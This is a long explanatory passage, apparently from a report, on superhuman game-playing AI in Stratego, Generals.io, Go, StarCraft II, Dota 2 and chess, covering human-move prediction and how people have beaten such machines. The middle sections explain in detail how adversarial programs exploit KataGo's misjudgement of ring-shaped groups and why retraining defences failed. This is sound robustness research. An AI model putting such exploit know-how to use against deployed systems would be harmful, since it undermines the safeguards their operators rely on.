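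Ataraxos won 15 games, lost 1 and drew 4. If a draw counts as half a win, it scored 85 per cent, which would correspond to a lead of about 300 points under the Elo formula. However, Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo fits Stratego imperfectly, because good players have to randomise, which narrows the margins between them.

Niemeijer had the advantage of knowing that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, so he could look for a weakness between games and keep using any he found. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, considered this a large handicap for the machine. Twenty games gave a strong player a fair chance to find a flaw, though another program could make thousands of attempts.

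Luck is an unlikely explanation. A player with an even chance of winning each decisive game would win at least 15 of 16 about once in 3,900 attempts. That calculation treats the games as independent, which they weren't, because Niemeijer changed his tactics as he went. All 20 games are public in AtaraxosAI's online archive, *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer*, so other players can examine how he lost.

Ataraxos also played demonstration games at the 2025 Stratego World Championship, from 1 to 3 August, outside the tournament and open to anyone attending. Sokota and colleagues, who ran the event, report in their paper that it won 38 of 40 games and lost 2, with no draws. Their figure is preferable to the 39 wins and 2 losses given in two press reports, Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) and RMF24's *Rywale bez szans. Sztuczna inteligencja ograła najlepszych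 w kolejnej grze strategicznej*. Because anyone attending could play, the score shows that Ataraxos could handle many styles of play, but it is weaker evidence of how Ataraxos would do against a field of champions.

Players who played against the program said it did not play like a person. It put valuable pieces near the front and arranged its army with less visible structure. It rarely used some common bluffs and tried others that experts consider too risky. When behind, it stalled and harassed its opponents in ways some found rude. An officer who practised against such a program would face a very strong opponent that does not play like a typical human.

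The same researchers built a separate program for Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side. It played 50-game matches against leading players, each a two-time world champion. A version without search beat the players ranked third and fourth in the world by 36–12 and 29–17, with a few draws. It led Niemeijer, ranked first, by 26–21, with 3 draws. If the two were equally strong, the program would still finish with a lead at least that large more than a quarter of the time, so the match did not settle which was better. A version with search then beat him by 31–14, with 5 draws, although he had already had 50 games to study how the program arranged its pieces.

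### DeepNash, the earlier Stratego program

DeepMind (2022) presented DeepNash, a Stratego program that learned by self-play and chose moves directly from its trained network, with no search during the game. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 counted games on Gravon, a Stratego website, and ranked among the top three players there.

Sokota and colleagues argue that this record made DeepNash look stronger than it was. Most serious players had left Gravon by then, and the site's final ranking for 2022 lists only 25 people. The opponents did not know that they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses that only a program would have. They also did not know that its strategy was fixed, which meant they could have safely tried the same trick again. Sokota's team is a rival and has an interest in making these points, but a later result supports them. At the 2023 world championship,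 DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met, including Niemeijer.

DeepNash and Ataraxos have never played each other. When Sokota and colleagues proposed a match, DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked. The programs therefore have to be compared by their results against humans. DeepNash won 68 per cent of its games at one world championship and Ataraxos won 95 per cent at another, against different people. Niemeijer beat DeepNash and lost heavily to Ataraxos, so there is little doubt that Ataraxos is stronger, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

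Ataraxos was also much cheaper to train, costing less than $8,000 at 2025 prices. DeepNash used 1,024 of Google's specialised processors for two to three months, which would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at the same prices. This estimate relies partly on one DeepNash creator's memory of the length of the run and the type of processor. Faster software and cheaper hardware explain only part of the saving. Ataraxos also learned more from each game, training on about 160 million games compared with DeepNash's 5.5 billion or so.

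### The Generals.io agent

Generals.io, an online strategy game, is faster than Stratego, where players have time to think and the board changes by one piece at a time. Each player starts with one base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 cells, and wins by capturing the other's general. Armies grow over time, and they grow faster for a player who holds more land. Players see only their own cells and the cells next to them. A public scoreboard shows each side's total land and troops, but not where they are.

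Both players move simultaneously every half-second, and each can give only one order per turn. This rule limits the machine's speed advantage without any special cap, though the machine still never tires or misses a turn.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in the preprint *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for the two-player game in seven days on four processors. They wanted to know whether a simple form of self-play would be enough. AlphaStar had trained against a large, structured league of opponents, and OpenAI Five had played some of its games against older versions of itself and received extra, hand-designed rewards for progress within a game. The Generals.io agent played only against its current version and received 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no rewards during the game.

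An untrained agent that moves at random almost never captures a distant general, so it would have had almost nothing to learn from at full distance. The researchers began with the generals 2 to 6 cells apart and widened the gap in five stages, to between 17 and 28 cells. The agent moved to the next stage once it won at least 60 per cent of 512 games against a random player.

Its training method, proximal policy optimisation, limits how much the agent can change in one round. Let r be the new probability of an action divided by the old one, and A the action's advantage. The agent maximises the average of

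min[ r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ],

where clip replaces any r outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of the range. If an action with a 10 per cent probability works out well and ε is 0.2, the agent gains nothing by raising that probability above 12 per cent in the same round. The limit prevents one lucky game from changing its habits too much. A separate bonus for randomness keeps it from settling on a narrow strategy too early.

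The agent trained on the quarter of its actions with the largest advantages, an idea taken from Ataraxos. The version that played people used a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds of training. This averaged version was stronger than the newest version in most of the tests, with a mean lead of 65 Elo points after the early rounds. Straka and colleagues suggest that it retains ways of dealing with opponents that the newest version no longer meets in self-play.

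Unlike Ataraxos, the agent has no separate network for estimating what is hidden, but it seems to have developed something similar. The researchers examined one part of its network that appeared to track the enemy general's likely position over 2,048 games of self-play. After first contact but before the general came into view, this part pointed to the correct 3-by-3 block of cells on 32 per cent of turns, compared with 1.6 per cent for a random guess. Because the agent was playing against itself, these figures do not show how well it could locate a human player's general.

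### Two months on the public ladder

Straka and colleagues entered the agent on the game's public ladder, where the site chooses the opponents, and left it unchanged for two months. It ran on a laptop under two accounts and came first in all ten weekly rankings published in that time. These rankings are weaker evidence than ten separate wins would be, because each carries over most of the previous week's record. As a check, the researchers recalculated everyone's ratings from 173,776 games played by 14,616 people, using six methods. The agent came first under all six. Under five of them, the chance that any other regular player was really rated as high was 3 per cent or less, and under the sixth it was 11 per cent.

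By 20 September 2026 the agent had beaten Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, by 189 games to 67 (74 per cent). It had also beaten shimatetsu, who shares the highest rating any human reached in the period, by 32 to 18 (64 per cent). The first result is very unlikely to be luck. The second is weaker evidence, because a player equal to shimatetsu would do at least that well about 3 per cent of the time. The second match had only 50 games, so the difference between the agent's two percentages could easily be chance.

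The table collects the main records. A dash between two numbers separates wins from losses.

| Game | Program | Year | Information | Opponents | Result for the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Deep Blue | 1997 | Everything visible | Garry Kasparov | Won the match |
| Go | AlphaGo | 2016 | Everything visible | Lee Sedol | 4–1 |
| Two-player poker | Libratus | 2017 | Imperfect | Four leading professionals | Finished ahead |
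| Six-player poker | Pluribus | 2019 | Imperfect | Professionals | Finished ahead |
| StarCraft II | AlphaStar | 2019 | Imperfect | Players on the online ladder | Reached the top league, with capped actions |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five | 2019 | Imperfect | World champion team | Won, with a restricted list of heroes |
| Stratego | DeepNash | 2022 | Imperfect | Players on Gravon | 42 wins in 50 games |
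| Stratego | DeepNash | 2023 | Imperfect | Players at the world championship | 19–9 |
| Stratego | Ataraxos | 2025 | Imperfect | Pim Niemeijer | 15–1, with 4 draws |
| Stratego | Ataraxos | 2025 | Imperfect | Visitors to the world championship | 38–2 |
| Generals.io | Agent by Straka and colleagues | 2026 | Imperfect | Mithraaaa | 189–67 |
| Generals.io | Agent by Straka and colleagues | 2026 | Imperfect | shimatetsu | 32–18 |

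Sokota and colleagues built programs with search for Stratego and Barrage, and both beat Niemeijer. The Stratego program scored 85 per cent against him and the Barrage program 67 per cent. The lower figure does not mean that the Barrage program plays its game less well, because single games of Barrage depend more on chance.

### Results against weaker players

Nearly all famous matches pit a machine against a champion to find out whether it has surpassed the best human players. The Generals.io record is unusual because the agent also played weaker opponents on the ladder, and Straka and colleagues report the results by opponent rating. The agent won 70 per cent of its games against people rated 100 or more, 80 per cent against those rated 90 to 99, 84 per cent against those rated 80 to 89, and 88 per cent against those rated below 80.

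Even in the lowest group, people won 40 of 346 games, about one in nine. Some of these players may have been quite good, since the group ranges from beginners to players just short of 80. The researchers do not say how the 40 wins came about. The agent may have started in a poor position or misjudged an attack that no stronger player would have tried.

The agent plays the same way against everybody, and weaker players lose to it more often because they make more mistakes. A program that recognised its opponents' habits might have won more than 88 per cent of these games, but the results don't show how many more. They also don't show how well the agent could predict its opponents' moves.

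### Results under changed rules

Changes to the rules have received much less testing. In one small case, Ataraxos trained under a rule that declared a draw after 100 moves without a battle, then played Niemeijer on a website where the limit is 200. The program handled the change well, but its designers knew about the difference and had given it the number of moves as a fraction of the limit. The network therefore received the same input for 50 moves out of 100 as for 100 out of 200.

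Larger changes to a game required new training. Sokota and colleagues used one general method for Stratego, Barrage and two card games, but trained separate networks for each. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, the program set a record for the highest average score, but its partners were copies of itself, so the result does not show how well it would cooperate with people. The researchers tested the program for *dou dizhu*, a popular Chinese card game, only against other programs. The Generals.io agent has learned only the two-player game, although the website also offers team games and free-for-all battles under nearly the same rules.

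Training a system on new rules can be cheap. For Stratego, training cost less than $8,000. But someone first has to write the rules into an accurate simulator fast enough to play millions of games. Sokota and colleagues limit their claims about practical uses to problems for which such a simulator can be built.

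## How people have beaten machines that normally outplay them

A match against a champion is a poor way to find a machine's weaknesses, because the champion plays moves that usually win and has only a few games to try anything else. Some researchers and players have instead looked for moves that work against one particular machine, even if they would be bad against any other opponent. The most thorough attempts have been in Go.

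### Training a program to beat KataGo

KataGo is a free Go program that learned by playing against itself and is much stronger than any human. One part of its neural network proposes moves, another estimates KataGo's chance of winning, and a search uses both to look ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, which gave it a far better model of its opponent than a human player could have. It could run that network on any position but could not read the network's weights. Because the attacker began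 by playing at random, the researchers started it against an early version of KataGo and moved it on to stronger ones as its win rate rose.

The first attack exploited the scoring rules. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Under the rules the researchers used, a few doomed stones inside an area can stop that area from counting as territory until the other side captures the stones. KataGo, playing without search, passed too early and lost 99.9 per cent of games. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

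They trained a new attacker against this patched version, using about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. At 4,096 visits a move, where KataGo is much stronger than the best people, the new attacker won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games against the unpatched program and 95.7 per cent against the patched one. At 10 million visits, which take more than an hour a move on a good home computer, it still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

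The attacker is nevertheless bad at Go. Tony Wang, a novice and the paper's first author, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. On a public server it played more than 2,300 games in a month and ranked at about 17 kyu, a novice's level. It spends much of the game preparing a trap that ordinary players see and avoid, and its other moves are too weak to win without the trap. Even against people, it predicted the replies KataGo would make, but Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its human opponents would have helped much. The results form a cycle in which the novice beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the novice.

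### What KataGo misjudges about circular groups

In Go, stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group. A player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker wins by getting KataGo to build a group that forms a closed ring, then capturing it.

In a typical game described by Wang and colleagues, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90 per cent before the tenth move. At move 20 the attacker began a small group that soon looked dead, and KataGo's stones formed a ring around it. From move 74 the attacker slowly surrounded this ring from outside. Until move 189 KataGo could have saved the ring with a move that a player with a few months' experience might have found. It played elsewhere and lost the ring and the game. In games like this, KataGo's estimate typically stays above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until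 one move before it.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network counts the same empty points several times. Information about a group passes from stone to stone through the network, and in a ring it returns to where it started. The network may have no way to detect that it has already counted those points, so it greatly overestimates the ring's safety. Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring itself mattered. They broke it by changing the colour of one or two stones, which left the best next moves and the likely winner the same. KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. This confirms that the ring causes the error but does not prove Wu's explanation.

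Extra search helps KataGo to a limited extent. In ten positions where it had made its decisive mistake at 1,600 visits, the researchers found that it chose a winning move in eight when given 500,000 visits. But in five positions from games it had lost at 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move after 1 billion. Attackers trained against deeper search set longer traps. In games against KataGo at 10 million visits, the decisive mistake came on average 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in games against a shallower search.

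### How Kellin Pelrine used the attack by hand

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who also co-wrote the paper, learned the method from the attacker's game records. Playing without computer help, he won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo and then the strongest program available on the KGS Go server. (Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* identifies his opponent only as KataGo.) He also won after giving JBXKata005 nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. In other games he beat KataGo itself and Leela Zero, another Go program, at 100,000 visits each.

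Pelrine had to build the inner group, wait for the program to surround it, close the outer ring without prompting the program to defend, and hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. His skill at Go therefore helped, though Vice reported that even intermediate players could exploit the weakness. Other people have since used the method against several top programs, including FineArt, whose code is not public.

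The attacking program adapted to different opponents much less well than Pelrine, who had understood the idea behind the attack and could adjust it. Without further training, the program won 6.1 per cent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, partly because it kept predicting the replies KataGo would make.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the weakness could be fixed. KataGo's developer had already begun to fix it. From December 2022, 0.08 per cent of KataGo's self-play games, and later a few tenths of a per cent, started from positions containing rings. This almost completely stopped the original attacker, which won none of its 400 games against the May 2023 version at 1,600 visits or the test's equivalent search setting.

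 Retraining the attacker against newer versions of KataGo brought the wins back.

Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. Each new version of KataGo usually beat the attackers it had already met, but the last attacker still beat the last version in most games at 4,096 visits. The added training also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. The original, undefended version won 66 per cent of its games against the final one.

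As their remaining defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, a neural network that can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had suggested that this might explain its trouble with large rings. Tseng and colleagues estimate that their program reached top human level at 32,768 visits, but a retrained attacker beat it too.

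The table shows how often the attackers won. "Ring" means a version of the circular attack.

| Version attacked | Defence | Visits a move | Attack | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | None | 4,096 | Original ring | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Ring positions in training | 4,096 | Retrained ring | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring positions in training | 4,096 | Retrained ring | 65% |
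| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring positions in training | 65,536 | Retrained ring | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring positions in training | 512 | Gift | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring positions in training | 4,096 | Retrained ring | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring positions in training | 65,536 | Retrained ring | 56% |
| Final version after nine rounds | Repeated training against attackers | 4,096 | Last attacker's ring | 59% |
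| Final version after nine rounds | Repeated training against attackers | 65,536 | Last attacker's ring | 42% |
| Final version after nine rounds | Repeated training against attackers | 512 | New ring | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Different network | 65,536 | Retrained ring | 78% |

In the gift attack, which involves no ring, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones as if it could then take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The new ring attack took less than 5 per cent as much computation as the program it beat, though it won only 4 per cent of games when that program's search used 4,096 visits a move. The defences therefore made attacks harder, especially against deep search, but none made KataGo respond as well as an amateur, who could simply capture the stones inside the ring.

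These versions of KataGo date from 2022 to 2024, and later ones may be harder to beat. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) suggests that the pattern extends beyond Go. AI agents on one side repeatedly revised attacks on a humanoid robot, while agents on the other revised its defences. The defences fixed particular failures, but later attacks got around them. When the defended robot faced attacks that had disrupted its mission without defences, it reached its goal in only 11 of 90 runs.

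### MaNa's win over AlphaStar

People have also found weaknesses during play, without training a program to look for them. The professional StarCraft II player Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, lost 5–0 to AlphaStar in December 2018, then beat a new version in a live exhibition game on 24 January 2019. AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* attributes the win to MaNa finding a way to exploit the program's blatant failure to manage its units sensibly.

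The two matches differed in other ways. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the December agents received information about all visible units at once, while the January prototype had to move a camera around the map as a person does. The prototype had trained for only seven days. In December, DeepMind also drew a different agent from a pool for each game, so MaNa could not test an idea in one game and use it against the same agent in the next. By January he had five games' experience of how such programs played.

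One game is not enough to separate the effects of the camera, the short training and MaNa's experience. It does show that a strong player could find and exploit a serious flaw within a single game. The flaw did not stop later progress. DeepMind (2019) reported that the version that reached Grandmaster level later that year also had a camera view.

### The public trial of OpenAI Five

OpenAI ran a much larger test of its Dota 2 program, OpenAI Five, by opening it to the public from 18 to 21 April 2019, partly to find out whether creative or unfamiliar play could beat it consistently. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI Five won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. In 3,140 of its 7,215 wins, the human players abandoned the game, sometimes before the main game had begun. Without those games, its win rate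 was 99.0 per cent.

Twenty-nine teams won the other 42 games. According to ONE Esports, one of them won ten in a row with a consistent strategy of split-pushing, in which players advance on separate parts of the map to stretch the other team's defence. Luck is a poor explanation for the streak, because even a team with a 50% chance of winning each game would win all ten only about once in 1,000 attempts.

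Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that defeats hand-programmed bots (*OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*). The streak doesn't contradict this if split-pushing worked but took great skill. OpenAI retired the program as a competitor that month, which left little time for other teams to master the strategy or for OpenAI to train against it.

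### Why self-play leaves gaps

Self-play gives a program most of its practice in positions that its own moves produce. Let V(s) be the program's estimate of the result from position s, and z the actual result of the game. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average error

L = E_{s∼d}[ℓ(V(s), z)],

where ℓ is the penalty for a wrong estimate and d describes how often each position occurs in training. If one kind of position makes up a millionth of the training positions, even very large errors there barely affect the average. An opponent who chooses every other move can steer the game towards such positions, often with moves that look bad. Search offers limited protection, because it relies on the same estimates to decide which lines to examine and how good they are.

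The passing attack fits this explanation. In 250 games, KataGo put its chance of winning above 99.5 per cent after its last move, but it won only 1.2 per cent of them. The attacker's own network, which had trained on such games, put the attacker's chance at 98.6 per cent, which was almost exactly right. A network of this general kind can therefore learn to judge these positions. Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo failed because the positions were so unlike those in its self-play games.

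But lack of practice cannot be the whole explanation. Later versions of KataGo trained on many rings and still misjudged new ones, although people see little difference between the shapes. The networks learned to handle particular examples without learning a rule that covered them all. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because a program explores little when its opponent has the same strength and reasoning. They have not tested this by comparing KataGo with an equally strong Go program trained in another way.

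The evidence is weaker for StarCraft II and Dota 2. MaNa's tactic and split-pushing may have led to positions that the programs had rarely encountered, but the published results do not establish this. Both programs also had more varied training than KataGo. AlphaStar first learned from human games and then played against a league of different agents, while OpenAI randomised parts of its training games.

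### Do weak players win by accident?

The people who won the games described above were mostly skilled. Pelrine was a strong amateur, and MaNa was among the world's best StarCraft II players. GamesBeat reports that 115 players beat OpenAI Five in competitive games, with an average rating of 6,500, and that 63 per cent of them held Immortal, the highest rank. Those ratings give little support to Irpan's (2019) joke, made before the trial, that a million teams rated 3,000 would have to win eventually. A beginner might make odd moves by accident, but to win would still have to reach a position that the machine misjudges and then play well enough to exploit the mistake.

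Wang and colleagues tested strategies closer to accidental play, using simple programs that played random moves, played near the edge of the board, or mirrored KataGo's moves across it. None did well against the June 2022 version of KataGo when it searched at least four visits a move. But an earlier version, about a quarter of the way through training, lost every game to both the random and the edge players when it used no search. After the researchers stopped it from passing too early, it lost only to the mirroring strategy. Random play can therefore beat a machine with a suitable flaw, at least when the machine is partly trained and uses no search.

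The lower-rated players' wins against the Generals.io agent are a more realistic case, but the reason they won is unknown. The claim that weak players often beat strong machines by accident is unproven.

### How hard it is to find and use a flaw

People who defend machine players can reply that these defeats required conditions an opponent may not have. The attacker that beat KataGo 97 per cent of the time needed computation that would have taken a single graphics processor about 2,223 days, or six years. According to Vice, it played more than a million games. It could also consult KataGo's network throughout. A chess attack in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) similarly needs access to the probabilities of the model it attacks, because it picks the legal move after which that model assigns the highest probability to an illegal reply.

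This reply is strong on how hard the flaw was to discover, but much weaker once someone has found it. Pelrine needed neither KataGo's network nor a million games of his own to use the method, and people have used it against programs that the attacker had never trained against. Someone who can practise on a copy of a machine, or on a closely related one, can also do the trial and error before playing the machine itself.

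Changing the machine offers some protection. The first KataGo repair defeated the original attacker, and retraining the attacker to win 47 per cent of games at 4,096 visits took another 1,155 processor-days. The retrained attacker won only 56 per cent of its games against the old version, down from 97 per cent, so the attack had become partly specific to its new target. But it still used a ring, which suggests that an update may defeat a particular sequence of moves and leave the underlying weakness in place.

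The 97 per cent figure is the win rate of an attacker that has already found the flaw. A new opponent's chance of beating the machine this way also depends on how likely that opponent is to find the flaw, which the Go experiments did not measure. The Dota 2 trial comes closer to measuring this, with 29 of 3,193 teams (0.9 per cent) winning at least once. That is not a general rate of discovery, however, because the players chose to take part, knew they were facing a machine and shared what they learned, and some may have won without finding a flaw.

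A long record without such defeats is weak evidence that a machine has no serious flaw. Amateurs and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited its weakness with rings of stones before their attacking program did.

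## Experiments on predicting the moves of weaker players

The program that beat KataGo could predict KataGo's replies by running KataGo's own network. Nobody has that kind of access to a person, so a model of human play has to be built from records of how people played. Chess has the best records. Lichess, a free chess website, has published more than a billion games with both players' ratings.

### How the test works

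The model assigns a probability to every legal move in a position from a human game, and researchers count how often the move with the highest probability is the one the person played. In a position with 30 legal moves, a random guess would be right about 3 per cent of the time.

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) set the pattern for later work. The researchers drew 10,000 games from each of nine rating bands, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, which gave about 500,000 positions per band. The average Lichess rating was 1525, so the bands run from weak amateurs to strong ones. The researchers left out each side's first five moves, which players often know by heart, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock, when people may play almost at random.

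### Why weakened engines do not play like weak people

Stockfish is a chess program far stronger than any human. Websites weaken it for amateurs by limiting how many moves ahead it searches. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg tested 15 such limits, and every version predicted the moves of strong players better than those of weak ones. The version with the deepest search matched 41 per cent of the moves by players in the 1900 rating band, about 5 percentage points more than in the 1100 band.

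Weakening Stockfish by limiting its search depth did not make it play like weaker people. At almost every rating, the strongest version predicted people's moves best, although it played far better than they did. A search five moves deep predicted them less well than both the shallowest and the deepest searches. A shallow search makes different mistakes from a beginner. Beginners often overlook a piece that the opponent can simply take, for instance, but a shallow search will not.

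The researchers also tried Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by self-play, and used snapshots from early in its training as weaker versions. The best of these matched 46 per cent of the players' moves. One mid-strength version matched 40 per cent whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

Their own program, Maia, has a network much like Leela's but was trained on human games. It comes in nine versions, each trained on 12 million games from one rating band. Each version best predicted the moves of players at or near its own level, with peak accuracy ranging from 50.8 per cent for the 1100 network to 52.9 per cent for the 1900 network. Even the worst pairing, the 1900 network predicting players rated 1100, matched 46 per cent of moves. Maia does not look ahead, and adding a small search cut its accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points.

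These figures include many positions where the move was easy to predict. All the programs did better when one move was clearly best, as when a player had to recapture a piece. The 1100 and 1900 networks chose the same move in 65 per cent of positions, so the most popular move is often the same for players of quite different strength.

### Adjusting to both players' ratings

Nine separate networks can give erratic forecasts, such as that a player rated 1300 will find a move, one rated 1400 will miss it and one rated 1500 will find it. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as inputs. It was trained on 169 million games, including many between players of unequal strength. The table gives the percentage of moves that each program predicted correctly on the original Maia test positions.

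| Players' rating | Stockfish, deepest search | Leela, strongest version | Maia 1100 | Maia 1500 | Maia 1900 | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1600 | 36.9 | 40.0 | 51.5 | 50.8 | 48.5 | 51.7 |
| 1600 to 2000 | 39.8 | 44.3 | 49.1 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.2 |
| Over 2000 | 44.6 | 47.8 | 45.9 | 50.8 | 53.2 | 53.9 |

Maia-2 predicted moves best on average. For the weakest group, however, it beat the old 1100 network by only 0.2 points, despite having much more data and a better design.

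The single network made more consistent forecasts. The probability it gave the best move rose steadily with the player's rating in about 27 per cent of positions, compared with 1 per cent for the nine Maias. Changing the player's own rating altered the move it predicted in up to 22 per cent of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in at most 6 per cent. People seem to respond much more to the position than to their opponent, at least online, where the opponent is usually a stranger.

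### Matching a player's strength

A practice partner should also win about as often as the person it imitates. Maia and similar programs lose too often to strong players because they copy the move that looks natural without checking it. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues addressed this in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) with a program called Allie. Trained on 91 million fast games, Allie processes a game as a sequence of moves, much as a language model processes text. It also predicts how long a person would think and whether they would resign.

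Allie searches more where people think longer. The number of continuations it simulates before a move is

N = ⌊c · t⌋,

where t is the predicted human thinking time in seconds and the constant c makes N average 50. The brackets mean rounding down.

The researchers tested several versions of Allie in 7,483 Lichess games against 2,412 people. They grouped opponents into rating bands and compared each version's performance in a band with the opponents' average rating. The mean gap was 127 rating points without search, 80 with the same amount of search on every move, and 49 when the amount of search varied with thinking time. Against players rated 2500, Allie performed at 2136 without search and at 2528 with the variable search.

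Adding search hardly changed Allie's ability to predict moves. On a separate test of 884,049 positions, Allie correctly predicted 55.7 per cent of moves without search and 55.9 per cent with it, while Maia predicted 51.6 per cent. A program can therefore gain almost 400 points of strength against experts while becoming only slightly better at predicting what people will do. Search improved predictions for players rated 2300 and above, who calculate more. Against players rated 1100, the variable search made Allie almost 100 points too strong, and the version without search was closer to their strength.

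All the opponents knew they were playing a program. Many praised its human style, but players repeatedly complained that it blundered late in the game.

### Adding the clock and the course of the game

Maia-2 uses the current position but not the moves that led to it. Tang and colleagues considered the effect of earlier moves small and left them out to reduce the computation needed for training. *Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) suggests that earlier moves matter more than they thought. Tarun Kumar S trained a smaller network on 117 million games and gave it the last 20 moves, the time limit and the time remaining. He tested it on 100,000 positions from each of 11 rating bands. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, for some of the bands.

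| Player's rating | Position and ratings only | With past moves | With past moves and clock | Real move among the first five choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1100 | 42.3 | 47.4 | 49.5 | 86.1 |
| 1100–1199 | 45.6 | 51.0 | 53.5 | 89.7 |
| 1500–1599 | 47.6 | 53.0 | 55.4 | 91.0 |
| 1900–1999 | 49.7 | 54.9 | 57.4 | 92.9 |
| 2000 and above | 49.4 | 54.6 | 56.8 | 92.5 |
| All 11 bands | 47.6 | 52.9 | 55.2 | 91.0 |

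Weaker players are harder to predict, but the gap between the lowest band and the best one is only about 8 points, compared with 29 in the earlier quantal response example. Half of that gap is between the lowest band and the next. A shortage of data probably doesn't explain the drop, because games between two players rated below 1100 were the most common pairing in Otter's training set. The lowest band covers everyone from complete beginners to players just short of 1100, and that variety may explain some of it.

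With only the last five moves, Otter still scored 54.0 per cent, so most of the benefit of past moves comes from the most recent ones. Tarun Kumar S attributes the benefit to momentum and personal tendencies, but a simpler explanation is that the last few moves show what each player is attacking or planning. The version of Otter without past moves or clock was about 5.6 points less accurate than Maia-2's published average, and adding the same information to a stronger network might help less.

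The evidence for Otter's overall lead of 2 points over Maia-2 is weak. Tarun Kumar S compared his results with Maia-2's published figures, which come from different games and leave out the opening moves that his test includes.

*Chessformer* (2026) introduced Maia-2's direct successor, Maia-3, which trained on games played up to July 2025. *Matilda* (2026) ranks Maia-3 as the most accurate predictor of human moves to date. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) then reported that a program with clock data beat Maia-3 by 1.3 points overall and by 4.9 points when players were desperately short of time. When the researchers shuffled the clock data, 4.3 of those 4.9 points disappeared. Maia-3 never trained on positions where players were so short of time, because its designers followed the usual practice of discarding rushed moves. This makes the data cleaner but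 removes the moments when people are under the most pressure.

### Why blunders resist prediction

Otter still underpredicts blunders, which Tarun Kumar S considers a limitation of all earlier programs of this kind. Tang and colleagues likewise found that prediction accuracy generally fell as the moves got worse.

Part of the reason is that blunders are spread over many different moves. Suppose 100 beginners face the same position. Forty play the sound move, and the other 60 split evenly among twelve bad moves, five players to each. The best single guess is the sound move, which is right 40 times. A model that always makes this guess predicts no blunders, although 60 of the 100 players blunder.

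Training leads to the same guess. If q(m) is the share of players who choose move m, and p(m) is the model's probability for it, training reduces

L = −Σ_m q(m) ln p(m),

which is smallest when p equals q. An ideal model would therefore give each of the twelve bad moves its correct 5 per cent. The sound move would still come first, and the usual test counts only the first choice. Real models also have to learn these small probabilities from few examples, because most positions occur once and never again.

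*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) criticises the usual test for ignoring this natural variety in human choices. Perplexity takes it into account by using the probability that the model gave to each move people actually played:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ_i ln p_i),

where p_i is the probability given to the i-th of N real moves. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely moves. Maia-2 scored 4.07, compared with 4.67 for the best of the original Maias. It also tended to give the real move a higher probability than Maia 1900 did, most noticeably when that move was a mistake. First-choice accuracy can hide this kind of progress.

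In some positions, the most popular move is a blunder. *Playing Dumb* (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder for the lowest-rated players and the best move for higher-rated ones. These predictions do not establish how many people actually blundered in each position, but they are what one would expect from common traps.

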